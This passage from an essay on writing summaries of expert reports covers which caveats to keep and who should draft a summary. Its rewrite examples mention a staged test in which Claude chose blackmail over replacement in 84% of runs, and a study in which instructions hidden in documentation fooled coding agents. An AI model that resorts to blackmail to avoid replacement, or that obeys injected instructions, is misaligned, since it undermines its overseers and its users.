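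Caveats seem to affect news coverage less than they affect how often posts are shared. In the press-release trial, suggesting a caveat didn't significantly change how many releases journalists covered. An organisation can therefore keep the caveats in its press release with little risk of losing coverage, but should expect to lose some shares if it keeps them in its posts.

### Which caveats belong in the summary?

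Repeating every caveat would make a summary longer and harder to follow, because readers would struggle to see which conditions mattered. Adding eight words to each of 60 sentences would lengthen the summary by 480 words, while adding eight words to only the ten sentences that need them most would lengthen it by 80.

A writer can decide which caveats to keep in a summary by asking whether each one might change a reader's decision. Suppose a report finds that a program translates 95% of emergency calls correctly, give or take one percentage point, in tests on clear recordings in three languages. A health ministry will buy the program if the figure is above 90%. The margin of error can be left out of the summary, because even 94% is enough. But the summary should say that the tests used clear recordings in three languages, because the program may do worse if callers speak other languages or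 shout over traffic.

Which caveats a summary needs depends on what its readers have to decide. If the ministry required 95%, the margin of error would matter a great deal. Authors often don't know what their readers have to decide, which is another reason to test drafts on them. A caveat that matters to only a few specialists can stay in the full report, as long as the summary refers them to it.

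Longer summaries also aren't necessarily harder to read, and some of the IPCC summaries became easier to read as they grew. It is often better to cut jargon than caveats, and *How to Communicate Science* recommends avoiding jargon.

### Who should hold the pen?

A report's authors know the evidence best, but they tend to write for other specialists. They may also leave out uncertain findings to save space, as IPCC authors do, or overstate results from their own studies.

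A chair can settle arguments and give the text a single voice. But the summary may then reflect what one person thinks is important, or make the group sound more united than it is. Maria Ressa made this kind of error when she described the UN report as "the minimum we all agree on", though she did so in a briefing rather than the summary.

Governments tend to weaken or remove findings about who should act, and to add material useful to them. Mach and colleagues classified the changes to one IPCC summary by purpose. Policy relevance and the conventions of the approval process were the only purposes that accounted for more changes in the meeting with governments than in the authors' earlier revisions. But government delegates also catch missing caveats.

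A communications office is good at writing short, clear sentences, and its mistakes usually come from the same skill. The writer drops a condition to simplify a sentence, or changes "is linked to" to "causes" because it sounds stronger.

The best arrangement is probably for a report's authors to write the summary with a professional editor, as the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment did for their summaries. Half of the eight IPCC summaries that Mach and colleagues examined scored about as well as those edited texts on word and sentence length, and the other half scored notably worse. Governments and press officers can then comment on the draft but not change its findings, and an outside reviewer can check what the authors left out. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement against the others.

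### Three rewrites

The UN panel's sentence credits "agentic AI systems in self-driving chemistry labs" with "more than a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery". It is 22 words long, and so is this version:

> In one study of one material, running experiments continuously let a self-driving lab collect data over ten times as fast (section 2.6).

The edited summary now specifies that the quantity is data collection and that the setting is a single laboratory that changed how it ran its experiments. The phrase "one study of one material" helps a minister judge how far to trust the result, and the section number shows where to find it. Section 2.6 would need a similar edit because it also leaves out the single laboratory and material.

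The corrected sentence is also less useful to the panel. The original was an example of how AI agents may bring economic and scientific benefits, but the corrected one is mainly about a better way to run chemical reactions, so the panel might prefer another example. Sometimes a sentence no longer supports the paragraph around it once a writer adds a missing condition.

Headlines have no room for section numbers, but they can describe a test. PC Gamer's headline on Claude Opus 4 began, "Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail in '84% of rollouts'". That is 13 words, and this has the same number:

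> In staged test, Claude AI chose blackmail over replacement in 84% of runs

The past tense describes what happened instead of predicting what the model will do. "Staged test" gives the setting, and "over replacement" shows what the alternative was. The rewrite omits "Anthropic says", so the story's first sentence should name the company and its system card, and explain that the researchers had closed off the model's other options.

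The UN panel's report has an 84% of its own. In section 3.4, it gives the success rate of attacks on widely used AI coding agents as "as high as 84%", without describing the attacks. A headline writer might turn this into "AI coding agents fall for 84% of attacks by hackers, UN panel reports". Section 2.6 has the missing condition, which is that the attackers hid instructions in material the agents read, such as documentation. With that, the headline could be just as short:

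> In study, hidden instructions fooled coding agents in up to 84% of attempts

A faithful summary keeps the words "up to" because 84% is the highest rate, not the average. A reporter who had read only section 3.4 could have kept those words, but would have needed the other passage or the study itself to say what kind of attack it was.
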